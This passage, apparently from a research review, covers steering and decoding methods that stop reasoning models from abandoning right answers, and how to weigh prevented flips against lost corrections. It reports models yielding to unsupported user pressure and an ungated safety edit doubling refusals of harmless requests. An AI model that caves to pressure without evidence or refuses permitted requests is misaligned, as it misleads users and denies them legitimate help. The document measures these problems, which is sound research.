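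That still isn't much evidence that the delay protects accuracy. Olmo's loss with the delay (0.7 points) lies inside the interval for its loss without it. On MMLU-Pro, unsteered traces from Qwen3 and the distilled model average under 4,000 tokens, so many finish before the steering begins and are never steered. We would expect steering fewer tokens to cause a smaller loss, whether or not the early ones matter more. Starting at a random token, with the same total amount of steering, would help separate these explanations.

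The reductions in length are much better established. For all three models, the intervals for the average reduction exclude zero with and without the delay.

### Fewer rechecks are not the same as fewer flips

Most of the backtracking that steering removed probably didn't involve an answer flip. Each model proposed only one distinct answer in 84% to 89% of its traces, and in those traces it proposed that answer 4.7 to 8.6 times on average. If a model writes 107, checks it and writes 107 again, removing the check saves tokens but doesn't prevent a flip.

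Traces with more than one answer were least common for Qwen3 on AIME (about 4%) and most common for Olmo on GPQA-Diamond (about 21%). These figures are not directly comparable with those from earlier work, which found several changes per trace by forcing the model to answer. A forced answer can come partway through a calculation, while a proposal has to appear in the text as a conclusion. The judge also missed about a fifth of the proposals that the researchers had marked by hand in math traces, so it will have missed some changes of answer.

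An appendix comes closer to measuring flips. Cheng and colleagues selected wrong proposals on questions where the model had also reached the right answer, and right proposals on questions where another trace had ended wrong. They then checked which answers the continuations from those proposals reached. The next table sums their counts across the three models, using the best α in each direction.

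| | No steering | Toward confidence | Away from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proposal, wrong final answer (harmful flip) | 58 of 652 (8.9%) | 45 (6.9%) | 73 (11.2%) |
| Wrong proposal, right final answer (useful correction) | 121 of 744 (16.3%) | 97 (13.0%) | 136 (18.3%) |

Steering toward confidence prevented 13 harmful flips and lost 24 useful corrections. Steering away from it added 15 of each.

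With steering, Olmo made 9 fewer harmful flips and 14 fewer corrections, and the distilled model made 5 fewer harmful flips and 8 fewer corrections. Qwen3, which was steered most weakly, barely changed, with 1 more harmful flip and 2 fewer corrections.

These numbers are small. If all the continuations were independent, differences this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time for the harmful flips and 8% for the corrections. The evidence is weaker than that, because each proposal contributed four continuations, which may not be independent of each other. The direction of both effects is plausible, since a model that stops sooner keeps more of its answers, whether right or wrong.

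Taken at face value, these rates imply that steering helps only if more than about 62% of the proposals it acts on are right, because it prevents 2.0 harmful flips per 100 continuations from right proposals and loses 3.2 corrections per 100 from wrong ones. Many models exceed 62% on easy benchmarks. But the rates come from questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, where the share of right proposals is likely to be lower.

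A gate that allows steering only when the current answer is probably right could improve the balance. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) uses a related gate. In early experiments, steering corrected some wrong answers but spoiled some right ones, so the final method steers only when a classifier predicts that the model will fail.

### Directions for backtracking and for correctness

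Researchers steered backtracking directly before anyone tried to influence it through confidence. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) increased and decreased backtracking in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on 50 new tasks by adding a direction to the models' activations or subtracting it.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied where such a direction comes from. To compute it, they had R1-Distill-Llama-8B write 300 traces, used GPT-4o to label the sentences that backtrack, and subtracted the overall average activations from the average just before those sentences. The direction worked best when computed from layer 10 activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. Those tokens usually include the start of the previous sentence, so the relevant state exists before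 the model writes "Wait".

A direction computed from the activations of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, worked about as well in the reasoning model as the one computed from the reasoning model itself. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Reasoning training seems to have linked backtracking to a representation the base model already had.

As controls, Ward and colleagues also tried random Gaussian noise, the overall average activations, an amplified copy of the current activations, and directions for two other kinds of reasoning step. The backtracking direction had a much larger effect than any of these. But the noise also noticeably raised the share of words that were "Wait", and by their informal reading the text stayed coherent. So some disturbances make a model write "Wait" more often whatever their direction, and a test of steering against flips should include random vectors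 of the same length. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* similarly compares its direction for steering yes/no answers with a random perpendicular one.

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", and they didn't measure accuracy. A steered model may write "Wait" without reconsidering anything, and the count became less reliable as steering got stronger. GPT-4o classified 63% of the flagged sentences as backtracking when the model wasn't steered, but only 48% at the highest steering strength.

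A more ambitious idea is to skip backtracking and steer toward correct reasoning. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues tested this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), using a model with only 3 million parameters, small enough to search thoroughly. They trained it on a number puzzle, such as making 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. One sample solution tries 6 × 75 = 450, goes back to the start, then tries 10 × 50 = 500 and subtracts 75 to get 425.

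A simple classifier could predict from the activations whether a trace would succeed. By the end of the trace, its AUROC was about 0.94, meaning it ranked a random successful trace above a random failed one about 94% of the time. Steering with directions for correctness barely helped. In the main comparison on 256 puzzles, no setting fixed more than five answers. One difference-in-means setting fixed five and broke four, and a classifier direction applied to every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) fixed three and broke seven.

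The controls make it less likely that a simple setup mistake explains the weak results. Reversing the sign gave no consistent benefit, and carefully chosen attention heads did no better than random ones. Nwadike and colleagues even optimized a vector directly to make correct answers more probable, but it fixed five answers and broke three. Steering at more points mostly broke more answers. With 256 puzzles per setting, a gain of about one percentage point could have gone undetected, but not a large one.

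One likely reason is that a signal that a trace has gone wrong doesn't contain the missing step. A vector that represents "this is going well" is the same for every puzzle, but each puzzle needs different moves.

A 3-million-parameter puzzle solver is very different from Qwen3, but a larger model gave a similar result. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, took medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts and studied the long attempts that failed. In some of these, the model may have reached the right answer and abandoned it mid-trace, but the definition doesn't require the failed trace to contain the right answer.

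The signal was weaker here, with a classifier distinguishing these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Liu then tried 29 steering setups on 1,273 questions, and accuracy stayed about the same in all of them. Steering instead along a direction shared by all kinds of failure lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The same code steered refusals, so a bug is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

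Liu proposes that the failure signal overlaps with activity the model needs to solve the problem. In support of this, removing the direction from the activations entirely lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions barely changed it (+0.3 points). In the two-number example, h₂ would carry part of the calculation as well as doubt, so no value of α could reduce the doubt without also changing the calculation.

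Both results concern fixed directions, so a vector that depends on the problem might still help. They also don't contradict the success of confidence steering, which changed the point at which the model stopped and wasn't meant to improve its reasoning. The section on accuracy and lost corrections covers directions that other researchers have built for yielding to a user's pressure. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) steered decisions with a direction taken from before the trace begins, a result that matters mostly for faithfulness.

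### Favoring the trace's conclusion at the answer

None of these directions targets a trace-answer mismatch. For that, one can change the probabilities of the answer tokens, as Li and colleagues recommended.

Contrastive decoding is a natural candidate for preventing answer flips. It compares two predictions for the next token and favors tokens that are more probable in one than in the other. Early versions compared a large model's predictions with a small model's. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that this improved logical reasoning but increased arithmetic errors.

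Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, compares a model's predictions with and without its own trace. With x for the prompt, z for the trace and a for an answer token, the new probability is

P′(a) ∝ P(a | x, z) · [P(a | x, z) / P(a | x)]^β

The ratio is above 1 for tokens that the trace made more probable, and β sets its weight. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary probabilities. Yamaguchi chose β = 1 after a search on training questions. The method needs no training, but the model must process two contexts for every answer token.

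Suppose a trace concludes A, but something in the question biases the model toward E. With the trace, A has a probability of 45% and E has 55%. Without the trace, A has 20% and E has 80%. At β = 1, the weights are 0.45² / 0.20 = 1.01 for A and 0.55² / 0.80 = 0.38 for E. After rescaling, A has 73% and E has 27%, so the model's answer will now probably match the trace's conclusion.

The formula can also promote an unlikely option. A third option with a probability of 5% with the trace and 0.1% without it would get a weight of 2.5, more than either of the other two. Any practical version needs a rule that excludes options to which the model assigns a low probability when the trace is present.

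The closest thing to a test on mismatches uses Qwen3-8B and the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. After humans labeled each trace as correct or incorrect, Yamaguchi compared the ordinary answers with the contrastive ones.

| Trace | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1,201) | 10 of 33 | 0 of 1,168 |
| Incorrect (118) | 0 of 110 | 0 of 8 |

Encouragingly, steering corrected 30% of the wrong answers that followed a correct trace (95% interval 17% to 47%) and made no correct answers wrong. By contrast, regenerating mismatched answers did much more harm than good on multiple-choice questions in Li and colleagues' experiment.

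The comparison isn't fair, though. The harm Li and colleagues found came from cases where the trace was wrong and the answer was right, and only eight of those cases came from GSM8K. They also had a user repeatedly pressure the model, while Yamaguchi's questions involved no user objections. A correct trace followed by a wrong answer is a mismatch only if the trace states its conclusion, which the annotation doesn't guarantee.

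In another of Yamaguchi's tests, each question came with a trace from a different question. Accuracy was 43.4% with ordinary decoding and 27.8% with the contrastive method, which is good evidence that the method makes answers depend more on the trace. That could do harm when a model abandons the right answer mid-trace, because the trace then ends on the wrong answer and the method would reinforce it.

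Accuracy also rose by about 2 points on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, and from 17.2% to 27.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH gain is hard to rely on without an explanation, because 17.2% is suspiciously low for a model that scores 89% on GSM8K. Cut-off reasoning or badly formatted answers could explain the low score. The sampling settings match those Qwen recommends with thinking off, so the model probably wrote short explanations rather than the long traces of a reasoning model.

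*DoubtLess* (2026) applies contrastive decoding to long traces to shorten the reasoning rather than to prevent answer flips. It contrasts predictions made under a prompt for a brief thinker with those made under a prompt for a verbose one.

No one appears to have published a test of contrastive decoding on answer flips under pressure. If the pull toward the user's option comes from the conversation, it affects both predictions and partly cancels out. If the trace itself discusses the user's option at length, as Li and colleagues think happens after several rounds, the contrast could strengthen that option instead. Their stored conversations would be enough to test which happens, provided the test also includes the cases where a right answer followed a wrong trace.

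## Finding the smallest intervention that works

A stronger intervention tends to prevent more harmful flips, but it also blocks more useful corrections and eventually damages the text. So the best setting is usually the weakest one that prevents enough harmful flips. Finding it requires measuring the size of each intervention, and the available measures often give different rankings.

### Five measures of size

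| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Tokens changed | Count the tokens inserted, deleted or replaced |
| Positions edited | Count the token positions where the program alters activations or probabilities |
| Relative length | Divide the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that site |
| Firing share | Divide the number of cases in which the intervention acts by the number of all cases |
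| Departure | Compare the next-token probabilities, or the whole continuation, with and without the edit |

For activation steering, the relative length is

r = ‖αv‖ / average ‖h‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. In the two-number example from the section on steering, the added vector (1.5, 2) has length 2.5 and the activation (3, 2) has length 3.6, so r is about 0.69. Reporting α alone would be misleading. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, a study of how to make reasoning models safer, used α = 1 in one model and α = 12 in another for edits that they meant to be similar in relative size.

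Measuring how much an intervention changes a model's answers requires a baseline, because two unedited runs also differ from each other. When Cheng and colleagues continued Olmo's traces from 500 answer proposals without steering, about 10 answers switched between right and wrong compared with the original traces. With steering at their preferred strength, about 17 switched compared with the unsteered continuations. Much of the apparent effect on individual answers could therefore be ordinary sampling variation.

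### One token can redirect the whole trace

*REACT* is the best evidence that an edit can be very small by one measure and very large by another. It targets unsafe output rather than answer flips. It builds a difference-in-means direction from safe and unsafe traces for the same 170 prompts, then trains that direction so that adding it makes the safe continuations more likely and the unsafe ones less likely.

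Adding this steering vector once, at the third token of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's trace, raised the share of responses with both a safe trace and a safe answer from 29.1% to 82.1% on 273 harmful requests. The model wrote the rest of each response without steering.

This model's traces usually begin "Okay, so I'm". The vector acts at "so", and in 94% of the pairs that could be compared, it changed the next word from "I" to "the". Zhang and colleagues tested whether that one word explained the effect by separating the word change from the activation edit. In one condition, they replaced the original word with the new one and left the activations unedited. In another, they edited the activations but forced the model to write its original word.

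| Change | Gain in safe responses, 273 harmful requests | Gain, 450 requests from a second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Activation edit, next word free | +50.7 points | +27.3 points |
| New word only | +49.6 points | +26.8 points |
| Activation edit, original word forced | −0.2 points | +0.7 points |

The new word alone reproduced about 98% of the net gain. The first and last rows involve the same vector at the same position, so relative length can't be used to tell an edit that changes half the responses from one that does almost nothing. Token count isn't much better, since changing one word led the model to write a different trace and answer.

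The 98% is a share of the net gain. It doesn't mean that the two successful edits changed the same 98% of responses, because some requests could improve under one edit and get worse under the other.

How much an edit changes the next-token probabilities also fails to predict the outcome. The researchers trained a separate direction for each of the first five tokens and scaled all five to the same length. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited probabilities ranged from 0.000002 at the first token to 0.093 at the third, and was higher at the fourth (0.025) than at the second (0.013). But when they used the directions at their original lengths and let the model continue freely, the edit at the second token gained 40.9 points and the edit at the fourth gained nothing.

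The fourth token could still be controlled, since the direction trained for the third token gained 45.4 points there. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the direction was poor, in which case making the vector longer would be the wrong response. A better direction can also allow a smaller edit. At half the usual length, the trained direction produced 79.6% safe responses, while the plain difference in means produced about 36%. At full length, both reached roughly 80%.

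### A search from zero upward

1. Fix the wanted reduction in harmful flips and the largest acceptable loss of useful corrections.
2. Measure both rates on validation questions without any intervention.
3. Raise the strength in small steps from zero.
4. Stop at the first setting that reaches the reduction within the permitted loss.
5. Test that setting once on new questions, against no edit and against a neutral edit of the same size.

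The neutral edit is an uninformative sentence with the same number of tokens as the text intervention or, for steering, a random vector with the same norm as the steering vector. If a gate triggers the intervention, another control should intervene equally often but on randomly chosen cases.

For steering the next word, Cheng and colleagues instead chose the vector's layer and strength by the largest effect, preferring a smaller strength only to break ties. This rule is reasonable for showing that a direction works, but it tends to select the largest strength. Their later tests, which steered every token from an answer proposal onward, allow a rough comparison with a search for the smallest effective intervention. The table shows the change in remaining tokens after mid-trace proposals.

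| α | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | Distilled R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −647 | −284 | −751 |
| 0.25 | −1,282 | −618 | −1,239 |
| 0.5 | −1,742 | −473 | −1,446 |
| 0.75 | −1,906 | +2,170 | −694 |

The smallest strengths in the table that save at least 600 tokens are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.1. The paper's preferred strengths are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, so a search with that target would have chosen less than a seventh of the preferred strength for Olmo. This example uses token savings as a stand-in for harmful flips because the paper counts harmful flips from right proposals at only one positive strength per model.

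The table also shows why the search should go up from zero instead of repeatedly halving a range. Halving assumes that a stronger intervention always has a larger effect. In Qwen3 the effect shrank between 0.25 and 0.5 and had reversed by 0.75, so someone who started at 0.75 could wrongly conclude that they needed an even larger value.

To see what the last step adds, suppose 12% of 900 right answers turn wrong without an intervention, and the goal is to cut that share by a third without lowering the correction rate by more than 6 percentage points.

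| Relative length | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 9.6% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 6.8% | 17% |

The search stops at a vector length of 0.2. On new questions, the model switches away from 12.1% of its right answers with no edit, 10.8% with a random vector of that length and 8.5% with the steering vector. The steering vector therefore lowers the rate by 3.6 percentage points. A random vector lowers it by 1.3, so the steering vector's direction accounts for the other 2.3.

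The reduction also falls slightly short of a third. This is common because each validation rate has a standard error of about 1 point, so the first setting to pass often does so partly by luck. Requiring settings to beat the target by a margin on the validation questions makes a shortfall less likely. Moving to a higher setting after seeing the test result would require another set of new questions.

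The search minimizes the intervention on only one measure. Steering a single token at α = 1 uses a longer vector than steering thousands of tokens at α = 0.1 but changes far fewer positions, and no formula converts between vector length and number of positions. For flips, the firing share is probably the measure to minimize first, because most traces contain no harmful flip.

### Replacing, appending and steering at one proposal

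Cheng and colleagues compared text edits with steering at the same points. They took 114 to 167 mid-trace proposals per model, all followed by a backtracking word in the original trace, and generated four continuations from each. They replaced the proposal with a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", added one after it, or steered the proposal's last token along the confidence direction. The neutral sentence was "So the answer is X".

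The next table shows how much each edit raised the share of traces that ended within 128 tokens. Without an edit, this share was about 3% for Olmo, 7% for Qwen3 and 11% for the distilled R1.

| Edit | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | Distilled R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, neutral | +1.6 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Replace, confident | +3.0 | +6.6 | +15.2 |
| Append, neutral | +6.2 | +18.2 | +23.8 |
| Append, confident | +15.9 | +27.3 | +44.2 |
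| Steer one token, α = 0.5 | +8.2 | +11.8 | +21.9 |
| Steer one token, α = 1 | +10.5 | +15.6 | +26.2 |

Appending a confident sentence worked best in all three models, but appending a neutral one produced 39%, 67% and 54% of that effect. Without the neutral sentence as a control, the whole gain would look like an effect of confidence. The confident wording itself added 9.7, 9.1 and 20.4 points over the neutral sentence.

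The neutral sentence had little effect as a replacement, so its effect when appended can't come from the presence of handwritten text alone. It more likely comes from stating the answer twice in a row, which Cheng and colleagues note models may do when they are about to stop. Appending "So the answer is X" can therefore suggest that the model is about to stop, even though the sentence expresses neither confidence nor doubt. Testing an equally long sentence that doesn't state an answer would help separate the effect of repetition from that of added length.

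Steering at α = 1 did about as well as the appended neutral sentence, somewhat better in Olmo and the distilled R1 and slightly worse in Qwen3. The comparison didn't include a random steering vector, so it isn't clear how much of the effect depended on the direction. Halving the steering strength kept 76% to 84% of the effect, which again suggests that full strength was more than necessary.

The probability that the next word was a backtracking word gives a very different ranking:

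| Edit | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | Distilled R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append, neutral | +6.3 | −3.4 | −10.8 |
| Append, confident | −2.7 | −13.9 | −31.0 |
| Steer one token, α = 1 | −47.9 | −70.3 | −70.8 |

Steering reduced backtracking words far more than any appended sentence did, but it ended fewer traces than the confident sentence. In Qwen3, it cut the probability of a backtracking word from 83% to about 13%, but the share of traces that ended soon rose only from 7% to 22%. As with word suppression, the model can go on rechecking in other words, whereas an appended sentence stays in the context. A search scored only on the next word would therefore favor steering, even though its effect often doesn't last.

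The best edit also depends on whether the goal is to stop the model's reasoning or reopen it. The researchers tried to reopen it at final proposals with sentences such as "Perhaps the answer is X". Replacing the proposal with such a sentence cut the share of traces that ended within 256 tokens by 16 to 18 percentage points in all three models. Appending the sentence to the proposal cut it by 19 points in Olmo but by less than 5 in the other two, perhaps because the original proposal remained.

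None of these figures measures answer flips, and the comparison doesn't include accuracy.

### Gates

*REACT* applies its vector only when a gate detects a harmful request. The gate is a linear test on the activations just before the edit:

s(h) = (h − c) · w, and the edit applies if s(h) ≥ τ

Here c is the average activation over the training requests, w is a unit vector pointing from harmless requests to harmful ones, and τ is a threshold. Zhang and colleagues trained the gate on 720 requests, half of them harmful. They used another 180 to set τ so that the gate caught as many harmful requests as possible while firing on at most 5% of harmless ones.

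The next table shows the effect on 500 harmless requests, each run three times.

| Condition | Refused | Usefulness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5.33% | 92.0 |
| Edit on every request | 10.67% | 87.4 |
| Edit with gate | 5.40% | 91.9 |

The gate fired on 4.7% of the harmless requests, and the other 1,430 responses matched the unedited model's token for token. It also fired on all 273 harmful requests in the main test, so it removed nearly all the side effects on harmless requests without reducing the edit's benefit. But the harmless requests were short everyday instructions, and the researchers didn't test whether the gated edit affects math or coding.

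Gating is harder for answer flips than for harmful requests. The prompt largely shows whether a request is harmful, and a version of the gate that read only the prompt had similar safety results and fired on just 0.8% of harmless requests. A flip gate would have to determine whether the model's current answer is right, which usually requires knowing the solution.

Harmful flips are also rare. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 traces contain one, and that a gate catches all 20 but also fires on 4.7% of the others. It fires on 66 traces, 46 of which have no harmful flip. That is much better than intervening on all 1,000, but the 46 could include traces where the model was about to correct a mistake.

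Cheng and colleagues measured an internal signal that predicts, in some models, whether the model will stop at a proposed answer. That isn't enough for a gate, because the signal doesn't predict whether reconsidering would help. The signal is how far the activations at each proposal point along the confidence direction. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, its correlation with stopping was 0.36 in Olmo and 0.58 in Qwen3. In the distilled R1, it didn't correlate with stopping in any kind of trace.

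The best place to detect a problem may also differ from the best place to intervene. In *REACT*, a classifier's AUROC for predicting unsafe output rose from 0.65 at the prompt to 0.75 at the fifth token of the trace. But the effect of a fixed vector fell from 55 points at the second token to 27 at the fifth and about 8 to 12 at the seventh to ninth. A program that controls the text could wait for a clear signal, then return to an earlier point and regenerate from there.

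The finding about single words may carry over less well to answer flips. In *REACT*, changing one word near the start led the model to refuse, which it could already do. After an answer proposal, a model can resume checking in many different ways, and the steering results above suggest that suppressing one backtracking word often isn't enough. Repeating the experiment with the swapped and forced words at answer proposals would test this. If the word alone produces most of the effect there too, a simple text edit could replace steering. The effect in *REACT* may also depend on the model. Qwen3-8B was already safe about 80% of the time, and an early edit raised that rate by at most about 6 points.

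### Acting only at uncertain tokens

A gate can also work token by token. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, intervene only where the entropy of the next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0 when one token is certain, 0.69 when two are equally likely and 2.08 when eight are. When H is above the threshold, the method uses the same contrastive formula as Yamaguchi, with β = 0.5, but compares against the model's prediction after the words "OUTPUT ERROR".

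Acting on fewer tokens worked better than acting on all of them. The table gives average accuracy across general, science, math and coding benchmarks.

| Model | No intervention | Every token | Best threshold | Tokens affected at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7% | 65.2% | 71.0% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 86.0% | 89.7% | 13.1% |

The gain for DeepSeek-R1-7B overstates how much the method would help in normal use. About a third of the average gain comes from GPQA-Diamond, where the score rose from 29.3% to 51.5%. The tests always took the most probable token, which made the model repeat itself on that benchmark before the intervention, and any disturbance that breaks such loops can help.

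Yang and colleagues also found that meaningless words such as "apple" improved accuracy, though less than "OUTPUT ERROR" did. As with the neutral sentence, part of the benefit comes from intervening at all.

They repeated the test with ordinary sampling on AIME 2024, running each of the 30 problems eight times. DeepSeek-R1-7B's score rose from 54.2% to 62.9% at a threshold of 1.0 but fell to 51.7% at 0.5. An 11-point difference between neighboring thresholds suggests a lot of noise. The headline gains also come from the threshold that scored best on the test questions, though the researchers recommend choosing it on held-out data.

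The method would probably not suit flip prevention in its current form. On questions that Qwen3-8B got right only with the method, words such as "however", "alternatively" and "wait" became more common at the uncertain tokens, so the method seems to encourage reconsideration. The paper doesn't report how many right answers the method turned into wrong ones. Preventing flips would require a different intervention at the same tokens.

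The paper's comparison table includes certainty-guided reflection suppression, a 2025 method whose name suggests an aim closer to preventing flips. That method scored 61.1% on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-8B, against 78.3% for the entropy method. But the unmodified model scored 73.8% in Yang and colleagues' runs, so the 61.1% probably reflects a different setup.

*A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses an alternative to entropy, a statistic based on the negative log probabilities of the k most likely tokens, and treats larger values as greater uncertainty. Anyone who adapts it should check the sign, because a plain average of these values is larger when the model is more certain. The average is 0.69 for two tokens at 50% each and 2.31 for two at 99% and 1%.

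Uncertainty about the next token may be the wrong thing to measure for answer flips. Cheng and colleagues compared the entropy of answers proposed mid-trace with the entropy of final answers and found no significant relationship between entropy and whether the model stopped. A model can also assign nearly all its probability to "Wait" as the next word, so an entropy gate would not trigger just as the model begins to abandon its answer.

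## Measuring accuracy and lost corrections

An intervention can prevent most harmful flips and still lower accuracy, because it usually blocks some useful corrections too. The net effect depends on how often the model makes each kind of change without the intervention, and on what share of each kind the intervention blocks.

### How often reconsidering helps and hurts

Zhou and colleagues give the most detailed counts by reasoning budget. They recorded every change between right and wrong answers from one budget to the next for DeepSeek-R1-32B on 60 AIME problems.

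| Budget (tokens) | Useful corrections | Harmful flips | Harmful flips per correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 118 | 38 | 0.32 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 87 | 52 | 0.60 | 46.5% |
| 6,000 | 67 | 58 | 0.87 | 50.2% |
| 8,000 | 43 | 61 | 1.42 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 24 | 79 | 3.29 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 11 | 83 | 7.55 | 54.9% |

Harmful flips overtake corrections at about 7,000 tokens. In s1-32B, another model of the same size, they do so at about 5,000.

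These are counts rather than rates, and they don't fit the accuracy column. Each correction adds one right answer and each harmful flip removes one. At 12,000 tokens, harmful flips outnumber corrections by 55, but the model had only about 33 right answers to lose, and its accuracy fell by the equivalent of half an answer. The paper also describes deterministic runs, which should give a whole number of right answers, but 55.8% of 60 is 33.5. The table therefore isn't a reliable basis for estimating how often flips occur.

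The researchers read a sample of 80 harmful flips, and their findings from it don't depend on those totals. In 54 of the flips, the model explicitly reconsidered its answer, so an intervention aimed at expressed doubt could have prevented at most about two-thirds of the sample. In 10 others, the text had become repetitive and unfocused. The researchers didn't read a matching sample of useful corrections, which may well contain just as much explicit reconsideration.

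The best single warning sign they found for harmful flips was the number of times the trace changed its answer. A combination of signs caught 80% of harmful flips with 76.3% precision. But a harmful flip is itself a change of answer, so the count partly includes the event it is supposed to predict, and these results may overstate how well a gate would work.

Other experiments were much more favorable to reconsidering. *REIN* (2026) tested a method that combines reflection on a draft answer with the option to abstain. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%).

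In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in its activations without writing a trace. The model backtracked on 32% of multiple-choice questions and ended on the right answer in 52% of those cases. Their breakdown of the abandoned answers contains only wrong options, so either the model never abandoned a right answer or the breakdown omits those cases.

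Accuracy in that model was 34% higher on questions where it backtracked. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy in long R1 traces was 12% lower when the model explicitly reconsidered. Neither comparison shows how reconsidering affected accuracy, because models may reconsider more on some kinds of question than on others.

### The condition for a net gain

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and makes 40 harmful flips and 60 useful corrections. An intervention that blocks 80% of both prevents 32 harmful flips but also loses 48 corrections. The model ends up with 16 fewer right answers, so its accuracy falls by 1.6 percentage points.

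Let H be the number of harmful flips, C the number of useful corrections, p the share of harmful flips the intervention blocks and q the share of corrections it blocks. The change in right answers is

pH − qC

which is positive only if

q / p < H / C

Here H/C is 40/60, or about 0.67. An intervention that blocks 80% of harmful flips therefore lowers accuracy if it also blocks more than about 53% of corrections. One that blocks both at the same rate always lowers accuracy.

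H and C must be counts from the same set of questions or shares of the same total. In the *REIN* data, H/C is 22/82, or 0.27. Dividing the two percentages instead (0.9/11.0) gives 0.08, which is wrong because far more drafts were right than wrong. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) avoids the problem by dividing both kinds of flip by all answers, so the difference between the two shares is the change in accuracy.

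Based on the *REIN* counts, preventing flips could raise accuracy on those 3,201 questions by at most 0.7 points, which would require preventing all 22 harmful flips without losing any corrections.

Some interventions that seem protective block nearly as large a share of corrections as of harmful flips, or even a slightly larger one. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) tested how models respond to peers' answers. Asking the model to reflect before revising cut harmful changes from 63.9% to 41.2% when all the peers were wrong, and useful changes from 52.7% to 33.4% when all the peers were right. Reflection therefore blocked 36% of harmful flips and 37% of corrections, giving a q/p of about 1.03. It would help only where misleading peers caused more flips than correct peers fixed. The confidence steering tested by Cheng and colleagues did slightly better, with a q/p of about 0.88, though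 this estimate comes from small counts.

Training may not easily replace the lost corrections. *First Try Matters* (2025) trained models on traces with different proportions of reflections that corrected a wrong answer. The models became no better at correcting a wrong candidate answer.

### Separate tests for pressure and evidence

When a user objects, an intervention should make the model resist pressure that comes without evidence but still respond to evidence. Ma and colleagues tested these two behaviors separately. After the model's first answer, the user either suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" or supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. The yielding rate is the share of initially right answers that became wrong under pressure. The updating rate is the share of initially wrong answers that became right with the note. In a third condition, the user presented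 the same note as their own opinion.

The averages below cover four datasets, on misconceptions, little-known facts, fact-checking and math.

| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates on a reference note | Updates on the user's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

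They then trained each model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. One training set taught it to resist pressure, another to accept evidence, and a third combined the two. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Training | Yielding | Updating, note | Updating, user's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
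| EX-FEVER | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

In the first row, yielding fell by 32.9 points, but updating fell by more, which an evaluation that measured only yielding would miss. Before training, the model yielded in 91.2% of cases on this dataset and updated in 79.9%. Those baselines come from a different split of the questions, but they imply that training blocked roughly 36% of harmful flips and 67% of corrections, for a q/p of almost 1.9.

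EX-FEVER's true-or-false format may explain part of this result. A model that reversed its answer whenever anyone replied would both yield and update 100% of the time. Making reversals rarer would lower both rates, even if the model used evidence as well as before. On PopQA, where answers are open-ended and dropping a wrong answer isn't enough to find the right one, the same training improved both rates. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because on AQuA, which has five options per math question, training against pressure cut updating by 18.3 points with the note and 53.2 with the user's version.

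Across all four models, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but updating got worse in 9 of those 12. The same training made Qwen3, which rarely yielded before training, yield more on every dataset. Combined training still produced a trade-off in 7 of 16 combinations, but the rule for counting these is strict. Gemma's result on EX-FEVER counts as a trade-off because one updating score fell by 0.5 points, even though yielding fell by 15.4 points and the other updating score rose by 4.9.

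The notes always supported the right answer, so a model that followed every note would get a perfect updating score. A fuller test would also include irrelevant or wrong notes.

### Why the two behaviors may be hard to separate

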